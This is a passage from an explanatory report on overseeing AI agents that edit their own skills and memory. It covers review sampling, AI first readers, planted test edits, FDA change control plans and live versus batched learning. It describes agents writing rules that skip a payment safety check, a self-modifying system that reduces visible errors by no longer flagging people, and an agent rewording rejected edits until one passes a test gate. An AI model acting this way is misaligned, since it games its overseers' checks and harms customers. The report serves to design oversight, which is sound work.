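The reviewer also doesn't see the episode that led to the edit. Newman and colleagues found that 49% of respondents more often meet code authors who can't explain or justify a change, while 26% meet them less often. An agent's edit has no author to ask, so the reviewer of the refund line has to open Tuesday's chat, find the three timeouts and check whether the payment provider had an outage. That could easily take most of the six minutes and can't be done in 72 seconds. Showing the episode's date, tool results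 and a link to the transcript beside the diff would save much of this time.

The text of an edit also doesn't show its effect, and permission prompts have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but allows any code in that script to run. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell what "continue" in the refund line will make the agent do.

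Reviewers can easily overlook deletions because they add no new text to question. Wang and colleagues found that deleting a rule from a skill lowered compliance about three quarters as much as adding one raised it. An edit that removes the duplicate check from the refund skill as cleanup therefore needs as careful a review as one that adds an exception to it.

### Choosing which edits to read

If the reviewer has only an hour, the simplest improvement is to read the edits in high-stakes areas instead of a random sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends mandatory human review for any skill used in a high-stakes setting such as healthcare, finance or law. Suppose that ten of the fifty daily edits concern payments and contain half of the bad edits, and that the reviewer catches 70% of the bad edits they read. Reading those ten takes the same hour as reading a random ten,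 but catches 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the day's bad edits instead of 14%.

This gain depends on sorting the edits correctly. A model that rates risk from the text alone might well classify a seven-word line about timeouts as a minor wording change. Sorting by file is cruder but more dependable, since any change to the refund skill would go to the reviewer. It would still miss memory notes about refunds, as would an approval gate that covers only skills.

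People may also avoid deciding in advance what needs review. Yan had a second group of participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow it, forbid it or be asked each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions that their rules referred to them, while people who decided on every action approved 40%. The group with rules got fewer prompts but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. The shop would have to decide firmly which edits need reading. Medical device regulators have a formal way to authorize classes of changes in advance.

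Random sampling is a poor filter, but it is a good way to estimate how many bad edits the agents produce. At ten edits a day, the reviewer reads 200 in 20 working days. If 2% of all edits are bad and the reviewer catches 70% of those they read, the chance of finding none in the sample is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.7)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06

If reviewers find no bad edits in a month, that is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 2% of edits are bad, provided the 70% figure is right. If a sampled edit turns out to be bad, the shop can read that agent's other recent edits. It could spend most of the hour on payment edits and also check two or three other edits picked at random.

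Batching related edits saves time because reviewers don't have to reread the same background. Suppose a reviewer spends four of the six minutes reading the skill and its background, and two on the edit. If all five of an agent's daily edits concern one skill, reviewing them together takes 4 + 5 × 2 = 14 minutes instead of 30. The ten agents then need 2 hours 20 minutes of review a day, still more than twice the available hour, and the real saving would be smaller because each edit has its own episode. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents said they had started reviewing related changes together or were doing so more, but this ranked last of eight ways to manage attention.

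A large batch can also hide a bad edit. In the same survey, 47% said they had encountered changes that were too large at least half the time. If the timeout line arrives with four harmless rewordings, a tired reviewer may judge the batch as a whole. Each edit should therefore have its own diff and its own decision, even when one person reads several in a row.

### A second model as first reader

A model can read all fifty edits and pass on only the suspicious ones. Suppose it flags 60% of the bad edits and 10% of the good ones. On an average day it flags

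0.6 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.5 edits,

which take the reviewer 33 minutes. The reviewer catches 70% of the flagged bad edits, or 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all bad ones. That is three times the random sample's catch in about half the time.

Some evidence supports this approach. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. But a dangerous command is often recognizable on its face, unlike the refund line. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models reviewed five functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on whether it could infer the broken rule from the code. Some bugs were wrong only by industry convention, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days.

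The rule against giving a refund before a duplicate check is complete is also a convention of the shop. A model that doesn't know this rule might pass the timeout line, and the human reviewer would then never see that line. A model from the same family as the refund agent may also accept the same shortcut. The shop can reduce this risk by giving the first reader its written refund policy and a specific list of things to look for. *MedSkill-E²* (2026), which revises skills for medical agents, has each edit independently reviewed before any testing, and the review includes a check for whether the edit wrongly changes when a rule applies.

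Having an AI review a change first can also make the human reviewer less careful. Newman and colleagues found that 46% of respondents worried, at least half the time, that their review was insufficient after relying on AI. Respondents who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't. The survey can't show whether the tools failed to help or whether the people with the heaviest loads were the most likely to adopt them.

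### Planting known-bad edits

The company can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known bad edits, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Suppose two of the ten edits a reviewer reads each day are planted. If the reviewer catches 28 of the 40 planted over 20 working days, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points. The company can use this rate, unlike the approval rate, to tell a trusting reviewer from an inattentive one. If the catch rate is only 10%, the approval gate mostly adds delay.

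Reviewing the two planted edits takes 12 minutes, a fifth of the reviewer's hour. Planted edits also have to resemble real mistakes. A reviewer who catches an edit that says "refund everyone twice" may still miss one that says "if the check times out, continue", so the best planted edits are past bad edits with the names and details changed. Bad edits are also far more common in such a test than in ordinary work, which may make reviewers more alert and the measured catch rate too high.

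Reviewers may resent hidden tests, so the company should tell them that some edits are planted without saying which ones. The system must also discard each planted edit after the reviewer decides, even if the reviewer approved it. In Anthropic's study, nothing dangerous ran when someone approved the planted prompt.

### Fewer edits, or undo in place of approval

The company could also limit the agents to as many edits as people can read. With ten reviews an hour and ten agents, each agent gets one edit a day. The company would lose useful lessons, since 49 of every 50 edits in this example are good. The limit might not stop the bad edits either. On Tuesday, the refund agent might well have chosen the timeout line as its one edit, because that line had just solved a customer's problem.

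An agent limited to one edit a day also has a reason to pack several changes into it. *MedSkill-E²* caps the total number of lines an edit can add and delete, so replacing one line counts as two. A cap like this keeps each diff readable, but the timeout line would count as only one line.

Undo in place of approval, the direction OpenClaw took in 2026, removes the queue altogether. The number of bad edits in force at any time then depends on how quickly people notice and remove them:

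bad edits in force = bad edits per day × days until someone removes them

If one bad edit takes effect each day and each goes unnoticed for 90 days, about 90 are in force at once. Adding the daily hour of random review, with its 14% catch rate, would reduce this to about 77. An alarm that cut detection time to ten days would reduce it to about ten without any advance review.

Counting refunds issued without a completed check would work as such an alarm for the timeout line, but only because somebody had thought of that failure beforehand. The alarm would not detect an edit that made the agent slightly ruder, or one that led it to refuse valid claims from people who write poor English.

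## Approving a class of changes in advance: the medical device precedent

When agents propose more edits than people can read, a company can decide beforehand which kinds of edit may take effect and which tests each one must pass. Medical device regulators already do this for software that learns. In a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), a device maker describes changes it intends to make later. Once a regulator authorizes the plan, the maker can make them without a new submission.

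### Why learning devices did not fit the rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they can be sold. Makers of high-risk devices apply for premarket approval. Most other devices that need a review go through a simpler process, the 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. New kinds of device without a predicate can take a third route, De Novo. Each authorization covers the device as reviewed, so a maker generally has to submit the device again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

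Those rules suit a device whose design changes every few years. A maker that retrains its X-ray software every month might need twelve submissions a year. But regulators can't ignore retraining, because a small change in a model or its input data can have dramatic effects, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) notes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European rules, reports that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices with a model they never update, although such a model loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change. According to Healthcare Dive, the AI devices on the US market when the FDA finished its guidance in 2024 were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt.

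### What the American law allows

The FDA proposed change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them a legal basis on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The U.S. Code now exempts a change from a new submission if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. It also sets limits:

- The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't use a plan to promise that it will fix an unsafe device later.
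- A device that came through the 510(k) process must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.
- The FDA may require performance targets for the changes, labels that keep users informed, and a notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

A further rule stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a maker gets a device cleared with a plan and then updates it five times. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, not the fifth update, unless the FDA has cleared that update in a new submission.

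### The three parts of a plan

The detailed advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance from December 4, 2024. Guidance is not binding, so "should" in the document means a recommendation unless it cites a law or regulation. It divides a plan into three parts. One of its hypothetical examples is software that watches intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable:

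| Part of the plan | What the maker writes down | For the patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it may make | Retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change | False alarms must fall significantly, and detection must stay within a set margin of the original device's |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and how the tests control the risks | Fewer alarms could mean missed emergencies, so the protocol limits any loss of detection |

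The FDA does not spell out an impact assessment for this device, so the last entry is an illustration.

The **description of modifications** should list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It should state whether software or a person will make them, whether every device gets the same update, and how often updates will come. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting input from additional camera models, and tuning for a group of patients the device already covers. The FDA is open to automatic updates, but considers them more complex and suggests that makers limit their range.

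The **modification protocol** covers data, retraining, testing and release. The maker has to keep test data separate from training data and fix the acceptance criteria in advance. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a planned change causes a version to miss its criteria, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. An appendix also includes a question about whether the maker has criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version.

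The **impact assessment** compares the device with and without each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

Comparing with the original device keeps small losses, each within the margin, from adding up to a large one. The refund shop needs last month's release as a fixed baseline for the same reason.

The FDA's examples also include cases where the maker needs a new submission despite having an authorized plan. In one, retraining gives the patient monitor an unplanned ability to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this without a new submission, because its plan contains no method for testing predictions. In another, the maker of ventilator software makes a planned change but tests it against a different *reference standard* (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in its protocol. This requires a new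 submission because the authorization covers the test method as well as the change.

Departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission. The FDA cites each plan's title and version number in its letter of authorization, so an inspector can tell which text the maker agreed to follow.

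American, Canadian and British regulators agreed on five principles for these plans in October 2023, in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), published by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator. A plan should be risk-based and "focused and bounded", which Med-Tech News explains as describing specific changes the maker intends to make. AgencyIQ's *MHRA, FDA and Health Canada offer “guiding principles” for predetermined change control plans* adds that plans should be transparent and work throughout a product's life.

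### Changes since 2024

The FDA reissued its guidance on August 18, 2025, a date inferred from *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The agency's web page for the reissue, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), describes the same three parts but does not list what changed.

In February 2026 a new FDA quality system rule took effect, mostly replacing the agency's own requirements with an international standard, ISO 13485. The rule affects predetermined plans because makers must carry out every planned change under their quality system. FDA guidance that would extend the plans to devices without AI was still a draft in May 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency's device center has made finalizing guidance on predetermined plans one of its priorities for the year.

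### A plan in use, and how many devices have one

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. When the FDA authorized the original device, it also authorized a plan for future changes. One part of the plan defines the permitted types of change, and another sets out how the maker develops, tests and controls each one. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to check that the new version was not worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

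Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so most of the makers of these devices probably worked from the 2023 draft.

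The count of makers with plans does not measure how much the plans allow. The FDA recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes, tests and performance requirements, leaving out trade secrets. Public summaries often lack other details that outsiders need to judge an update. Only 43.5% of the 168 summaries reported patients' sex, and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity, so readers of the rest could not tell whether the original tests covered the groups an update might affect.

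### The European rule

The EU AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against its requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider predetermined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

| | US medical devices | EU AI Act |
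|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 515C | Articles 3(23) and 43(4) |
| What it covers | Devices that the FDA authorizes | High-risk AI systems that continue to learn |
| Where the planned changes appear | A plan within the marketing submission | The technical documentation |
| Required detail | Three parts, according to nonbinding guidance | Not specified |
| A significant change outside the plan | Likely needs a new submission | Needs a new assessment |

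According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, providers can't tell how precisely they have to define future changes because this detail is missing. Medical AI also falls under the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation, which has a different notion of a significant change. A proposed reform would add change control plans to that regulation. There is little practice to learn from so far. The Act's obligations for AI credit scoring, for example, apply only from December 2027 (Akhtyamov, 2026, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*).

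### Applying the idea to agents that edit themselves

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls the change control plan the "regulatory hinge" for medical agents that modify themselves, because regulators designed approval for products that don't change. Akhtyamov designs an agent whose changes a provider could describe in advance under Article 43(4). The model's weights stay fixed. The agent can change only its *harness*, the instructions and tool logic around the model, by choosing from a fixed set of edits and a library of ready-made components. Every change must pass the same gate, which records it before it goes live.

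He tested the gate in a simulation of a lender that screens customers and their owners for sanctions and similar risks. Partway through, the screening rule changed, for instance by raising the ownership share at which a customer needs a flag. The old harness then flagged too many people. The gate accepted an edit only if it met two conditions on stored past cases:

1. It significantly reduced the type of error that had prompted it.
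2. It turned no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones.

In 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on past cases held back from the gate. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors in recent cases. This check accepted 550 edits, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged.

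The simulated analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging people. The refund agent made the same kind of mistake, because it could see a customer waiting but not the double payments its new line would cause.

The simulation also exposed a weakness of tests that people fix in advance. When the gate tested edits against the old screening rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were exactly correct. A person had to write down the new rule before the system could relabel the stored cases. Even with correct labels, the 0.5% limit blocked the correct edit in half the runs of the hardest setting. Raising the limit to 1% solved this without letting in any harmful edit.

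These results are weak evidence about language models, because the simulation contained none. A program picked edits at random from a list, and the library already held the right repair. Akhtyamov also notes that the unseen cases closely resembled the ones the gate used, so he expected zero harmful edits among them. No regulator has reviewed the design.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) did use AI models to revise the rule by which six modules voted on six proposals. The revision raised the number of accepted proposals from two to three and kept every condition the researchers had declared fixed. But it was a single revision in a small experiment.

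### A plan for the refund agent

The shop and the following plan are invented, and the plan has no legal standing. It adapts the FDA's three parts. Sections 1 and 2 describe the modifications, sections 3 and 4 are the protocol, and section 5 is the impact assessment.

```
plan: refund-agent changes, version 1
approved by: head of payments
valid for: the model and tools in release 42

1. THE AGENT MAY CHANGE, WITHOUT ASKING
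   A. retries of the duplicate-payment check: 1 to 5
   B. wait before each retry: 10 to 60 seconds, in steps of 10
   C. message to a waiting customer: one of three approved texts
   D. wording and order of the steps for finding an order
      (file lookup.md only)

2. A PERSON ALWAYS DECIDES ON
   - whether, when, whom and how much to pay
   - any exception to a check
   - the skill's description, scripts and all other settings
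   - memory notes about payments
   - the tests and this plan

3. EVERY EDIT MUST PASS
   - 60 forced timeouts: no refund without a completed check
   - 60 repeat requests: no second payment
   - 350 hidden requests: no significant fall in success
     against release 42 or against the latest version
   After two failures, the edit goes to a person.

4. RETURN TO THE LAST VERSION THAT PASSED IF
   - the agent issues a refund without a completed check
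   - the shop pays anyone twice
   - colleagues receive over 20 cases on a day without an outage
   - a file's hash differs from the release manifest

5. KNOWN RISKS
   - long waits may annoy customers (limited by A and B)
   - many small edits may add up (compare with release 42)
```

On the Tuesday of the outage, the agent could have tried the check five times, told the customer the refund might take a day, and passed the case to a colleague. The line "If the duplicate-payment check times out, continue" is an exception to a check, so it would have needed a person's approval. To enforce this, the shop has to make the file with the payment steps read-only. Otherwise the agent would decide for itself whether its edit was an exception.

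If an edit made the agent skip the check in 5% of timeouts, a test with sixty forced timeouts would have about a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95).

### Where the plan fits and where it fails

The plan works best for items A to C, which allow 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 combinations. The shop can run the 60 forced timeouts on every combination before any customer encounters it. That takes 5,400 runs, or about $160 at the three cents a run in Bhardwaj's experiments. The agent can still adapt to a slow payment provider, and none of the combinations contains an instruction to skip the check. But the agent can't learn anything else, such as a new rule for gift cards. Akhtyamov accepts the same limitation in his design, where engineers have to make any change that the fixed set of edits can't express.

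The plan is much weaker for item D, which allows free text. Suppose the agent adds this line to `lookup.md`: "If the order shows as returned, the customer is owed a refund and no further checks are needed." The line is in a permitted file and appears to concern finding orders. But the model reads all its instructions as one text, so it may pay the refund without the duplicate check. The forced timeouts would catch this only if the test orders included returned goods. A cautious shop would drop item D or send those edits to a person for review.

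Akhtyamov argues that only changes to text and tool logic are reviewable, because nobody can break a change in a model's weights into named edits. The FDA nevertheless authorizes plans for retraining the models in medical devices, which changes their weights. This is probably acceptable because the devices do such narrow tasks. A patient monitor either sounds an alarm or stays silent, and the maker can compare its decisions with known outcomes. The refund agent's edits are far easier to read, but the agent can write any message and use several tools, so a fixed set of tests covers much less of what it might do.

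Few agents have tests that meet the standard for medical devices. The FDA says test data should generally come from several sites that supplied none of the training data, and it expects makers to justify how they decide which answers are correct. Only about a third of the public skills that Huang and colleagues studied included steps for verifying a result.

Reusing a test also makes it less reliable, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this. Suppose a harmful edit has a 20% chance of passing. If the agent keeps rewording it and makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. The sample plan's limit of two attempts reduces this to 36%. The agent could get around the limit by submitting the reworded edit as a new one, so the shop should also count all attempts prompted by the same episode together.

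The shop also writes, approves and enforces its own plan. If an employee raises the limit on colleagues' cases from 20 to 100 because the alarm is annoying, no regulator will object. A shop's refund agent is not a medical device and probably not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Even for banks, US regulators left agentic AI out of the guidance on managing models that they revised in April 2026. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends separating the system that proposes a change from whoever authorizes it, and warns that using a different verifier does not guarantee independence. In the shop, that means at least keeping the plan, the tests and the approval setting under an account the agent can't use.

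*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is stricter than the sample plan. It recommends testing each new skill in a sandbox without production data or outside connections, then having a person approve its move into the production library. The shop could follow that advice for new skills and still let the agent adjust items A to C by itself.

A plan also expires when its assumptions change. Akhtyamov's design gives no protection if a provider updates a hosted model without notice, so the sample plan is valid only for the model and tools in release 42. If the shop starts allowing refunds without a manager's approval for 60 days instead of 30, the old tests will reject every edit that follows the new policy until somebody rewrites the tests. Often no plan could have listed the lessons an agent learns from an unexpected event, so a person still has to read those.

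## Learning live and learning in reviewed batches

A person still has to read lessons that no plan could list in advance, but the shop can choose when to have them read. In *live self-modification*, an agent's edits take effect during or right after the work that prompted them. In *batched learning*, a system collects lessons from many episodes and applies them together, outside live work. The timeout line was a live edit because the refund agent wrote it at the end of one chat and followed it in the next.

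These definitions combine when an edit takes effect with how much evidence it rests on. A system can wait until night and then write a rule from a single chat, or read fifty chats and change its skill immediately. Whether anyone checks the edit is a separate choice. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that collects sessions by day and revises skills at night, with a validator that filters the revisions before users get them the next morning. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), which ran parts of SkillClaw's released code in its own tests, still calls it "ungated" because every session feeds the revisions, whether or not it went well.

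### When three products learn

OpenClaw learns live in two ways. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent can correct a learned skill as soon as the skill misleads it, and can write up a new procedure after finishing a difficult task, without waiting for the turn to end. OpenClaw's background review then searches the conversation for lessons the agent did not save. The review becomes due when a session reaches ten model iterations (single steps of the agent's loop), starts after 30 quiet seconds, and makes at most one change.

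A simple refund might take five steps and never trigger a review, while a chat with repeated timeouts and an impatient customer could easily reach ten. Reviews therefore probably concentrate on troubled conversations, which contain the most lessons but are the least typical. The count also restarts when the agent changes a learned skill itself, so that saved work isn't reviewed twice. If the refund agent had patched its own skill, the review would not have checked the timeout line.

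An earlier version of OpenClaw also reviewed and edited all learned skills weekly, as described in its *Collection review*. New sessions loaded the edits immediately, while running sessions kept the old text. The current documentation lists other maintenance instead, including a daily pass that shortens one oversized skill.

Hermes has a live process and a weekly one. Its background review runs about every ten turns, and any change applies immediately unless approval is turned on. The curator runs when seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. By default, the curator uses no model and only archives unused skills. Nous Research's documentation says in one place that a skill is archived after 30 days without use, and in another that it is archived after 90.

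Merging skills is off by default because it uses tokens and makes broad changes to the library. An owner can start with a dry run, which produces the report without changing anything. If merging is on, the real run may differ from the dry run because a model makes the decisions again. The curator works from skill files and usage records, so it could tidy the timeout line without detecting that the payment provider had recovered.

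Claude's agents write notes as they work. A later process called dreaming reorganizes these notes in a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each dream reads one memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions, and takes from minutes to a few hours. The agent uses the new store only after a developer attaches it to future sessions.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that can update memory automatically or after review. In the automatic case, a program presumably attaches the new memory store without waiting for a person. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic talk, developers can also start a dream by hand or whenever an agent finishes a task. A dream that ran after every task, read one session and had its output attached automatically would be very close to live learning.

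| Mechanism | Evidence it reads | When an edit takes effect | Human check by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, agent's own patch | One conversation | In the same turn | None |
| OpenClaw, background review | One conversation | When the review finishes | None, but an undo button |
| Hermes, background review | One conversation | When the review finishes | None |
| Hermes, curator | Skill files and usage records | Weekly, when the agent is idle | None, but an optional dry run |
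| Claude, notes during work | The current session | When the agent writes them | None |
| Claude, dreaming | A memory store and up to 100 sessions | When someone attaches the new store | The developer decides |

### What a bad edit does in a week

If an agent uses a skill 40 times a day and a bad live edit goes unnoticed for a week, the edit affects 280 runs. If a person reviews each day's edits before they take effect and rejects this one, it affects none. A good edit also waits a day, though, so 40 runs go ahead without it. Daily batches without review would only delay the 280 bad runs by a day.

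Assume again that one edit in twenty is bad and that the reviewer catches half of those. Let h be the average harm per run from a bad edit, and g the average gain per run from a good one. Leaving out the reviewer's time, the reviewed batch is better when

0.05 × 0.5 × 280 × h > 0.95 × 40 × g

This simplifies to 7h > 38g, so the batch is better only if a bad edit does more than about 5.4 times as much harm per run as a good edit does good. If nobody noticed the bad edit for 90 days, the left side would be 90h, and the batch would be better even if a bad edit did only half as much harm per run as a good one did good.

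Counting runs can exaggerate the harm from an edit, because the edit may matter in only a few of them. The refund skill runs 200 times a day, or 1,400 times a week, but the duplicate check times out in only about 28 of those 1,400 runs, and the timeout line leads to about 1.4 double payments. An edit to the step that looks up orders would affect all 1,400 runs.

### Experiments on the timing of updates

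A single live edit often makes a skill worse. In *EvoGuard*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite a skill after each attempt at a household chore in ALFWorld, then scored every version on separate test tasks. Of 1,137 rewrites, 50.0% scored higher than the version they replaced and 42.2% scored lower. Most score changes were small, and some were probably noise, since each skill got only one attempt at each test task. But scores fell by at least 10% in 7.7% of the rewrites and rose by at least that much in 11.3%.

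Averaged over two small models, accepting every rewrite still gave 45.5% success, compared with 36.7% without skills. A selector trained to choose the better of the old and new text reached 56.5%. It needs no trial runs to make a decision, so it is fast enough to check live edits. But it learned from skills that the researchers had already scored, so it would probably catch the timeout line only if those scores had counted double payments.

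Repeated live updates can also cause cumulative damage. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles it could solve without memory. The model wrote notes from the correct solutions. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles by the tenth round, but it kept solving all of them when it processed all 19 together in each update.

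The researchers then tested which part of the live update caused the harm. In each row of this table except the last, the model updated its notes after every puzzle:

| What the model could do with its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
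| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Much of the harm therefore came from rewriting old notes and letting them influence new ones, and a live system can avoid both. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and summarizing them selectively. More capable models also had this problem. When GPT-5.5 managed its own notes, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

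Results for skills are less clear. *Trace2Skill* compared three schedules for improving a spreadsheet skill from the same failed runs: an edit after every run, an edit after every four runs, and one edit based on all of them. With the larger of two models, the pass rates on new tasks were 61.8%, 59.0% and 65.8%, respectively. With the smaller model, the three pass rates were within about one point of each other, and editing after every run did better on two other measures. The single edit took about 3 minutes, compared with 60 for editing after every run.

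Waiting too long may also lower performance. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents turn their experience into procedures every 2, 5, 10 or 20 coding tasks. The average scores were 45.1, 49.4, 46.9 and 47.3, compared with 48.0 without any memory, so only the five-task interval helped, by 1.4 points. They tested the intervals on one model and one kind of task, so the best interval for another agent could easily be different.

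Delay is more clearly harmful for facts than for rules. In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), delaying writes to one system's long-term memory lowered its accuracy on questions about long conversations. A customer's new address is useful in the next message, but a rule about timeouts becomes more reliable with more evidence, so the shop could reasonably save facts live and hold rules for a batch.

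### Anthropic's evidence for dreaming

Anthropic's launch post reports that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in tests run by Harvey, a legal AI company. This is a company's claim about its customer, without a published method. The post doesn't specify the number of tasks, the starting rate, or whether the comparison agents had no memory or took ordinary notes. According to jc-aiwiki, the result comes from a single legal benchmark.

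A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means Harvey's agents started at about 17% or lower. The lessons they kept included workarounds for file types and tools. An agent that can't open a file fails the whole task, so one workaround could raise the completion rate a great deal. An agent that already completes 90% of its tasks has far less room to improve.

Anthropic has also described an experiment, summarized in the personal notes *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, in which a dream corrected a mistake made during live play. Claude was playing Pokémon Red and had recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain. A dream checked this record against the transcript and fixed it, and that run got past the mountain. A run with the wrong record and a run without memory did not. According to the summary, Anthropic also warns that if a dream promotes a wrong record into the text that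 always loads, the error reaches every session. Anthropic considers how often to dream an open question.

### A correction that can't wait

Suppose the refund tool starts reading amounts in cents on Wednesday morning, so an entry of 40 pays a customer 40 cents. If the fix waits for the nightly batch, the shop underpays nearly everyone it refunds that day. An employee who notices the problem can edit the skill immediately. If the agent notices first, it should be able to act without waiting for a reviewer.

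But customers can abuse an exception for urgent edits by inventing emergencies. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known early example of the risk of learning from strangers. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post racist messages.

The shop can give the agent a switch that pauses refunds and sends every case to an employee. The agent can turn it on at any time, but only an employee can turn it off. A customer who fakes an emergency can then slow the shop down but can't get money out of it. A switch is safer than a rule that permits "stricter" edits to the skill, because someone would have to review each edit to judge whether it makes the skill stricter.

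*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a middle way for other lessons, in which new memories enter a temporary "hot" buffer and move to long-term storage only after passing quality checks. It leaves open how long memories should stay in the buffer and what happens if it fills up before then. If the timeout line had gone into such a buffer and expired at midnight, it would have been in effect only on Tuesday. During a three-hour outage the shop gets about 25 refund requests, and one in twenty is a repeat, so even the temporary line would have caused about one double payment.

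### A batch that nobody reads

A dream can read at most 100 sessions, so a shop with 200 refund chats a day would need two dreams a day, each producing a reorganized store. If 60 notes have changed, reading them at six minutes each takes six hours. A reviewer with one hour might approve the store after a glance, and the shop would then get its updates late with almost no protection from the review.

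It is better to limit a batch by the reviewer's time than by the number of sessions. If the reviewer has an hour, the system should propose the ten most useful changes and hold the rest. Anthropic recommends starting with a small batch of sessions, but even a few sessions can lead to many changes.

Dreams also accept instructions, including which content to leave unchanged. The shop could list its notes about payments, and a program could then check in less than a second whether their hashes match in the old and new stores. If the reviewer finds a bad note elsewhere, they can correct it in the new store before attaching the store, and keep the rest.

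### One day's outage as a permanent rule

A nightly batch on Tuesday would include the whole afternoon of timeouts. It would also include evening chats in which the check worked again, which the refund agent could not have seen when it wrote its line. A careful summary could conclude that the trouble had passed. But the batch would contain many similar lessons from the same three hours, and the longer the period it covers, the less they dominate:

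| Period the batch covers | Timeouts in the batch | Share caused by the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday only | About 28 | 88% |
| One week | About 52 | 48% |
| 30 days | About 144 | 17% |

Summarizing can also make a lesson too general. Zhang and colleagues found that models strip out the conditions under which a lesson applies, so "continue during an outage" can become "continue". In one of their experiments, a model's notes had about five times the rate of overgeneralized entries when it consolidated them across a series of different tasks rather than one task at a time. Refund chats should therefore be in a separate batch from delivery questions.

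Even a month of chats may lack the most important evidence, because customers rarely mention that the shop has already paid them. The colleague who handles the timeouts finds this out by looking up the payment. If a 30-day batch included those findings, it would show that about seven of the 144 timeouts were on requests from customers who had already received their money. The shop would learn what the check is for without having paid anyone twice.

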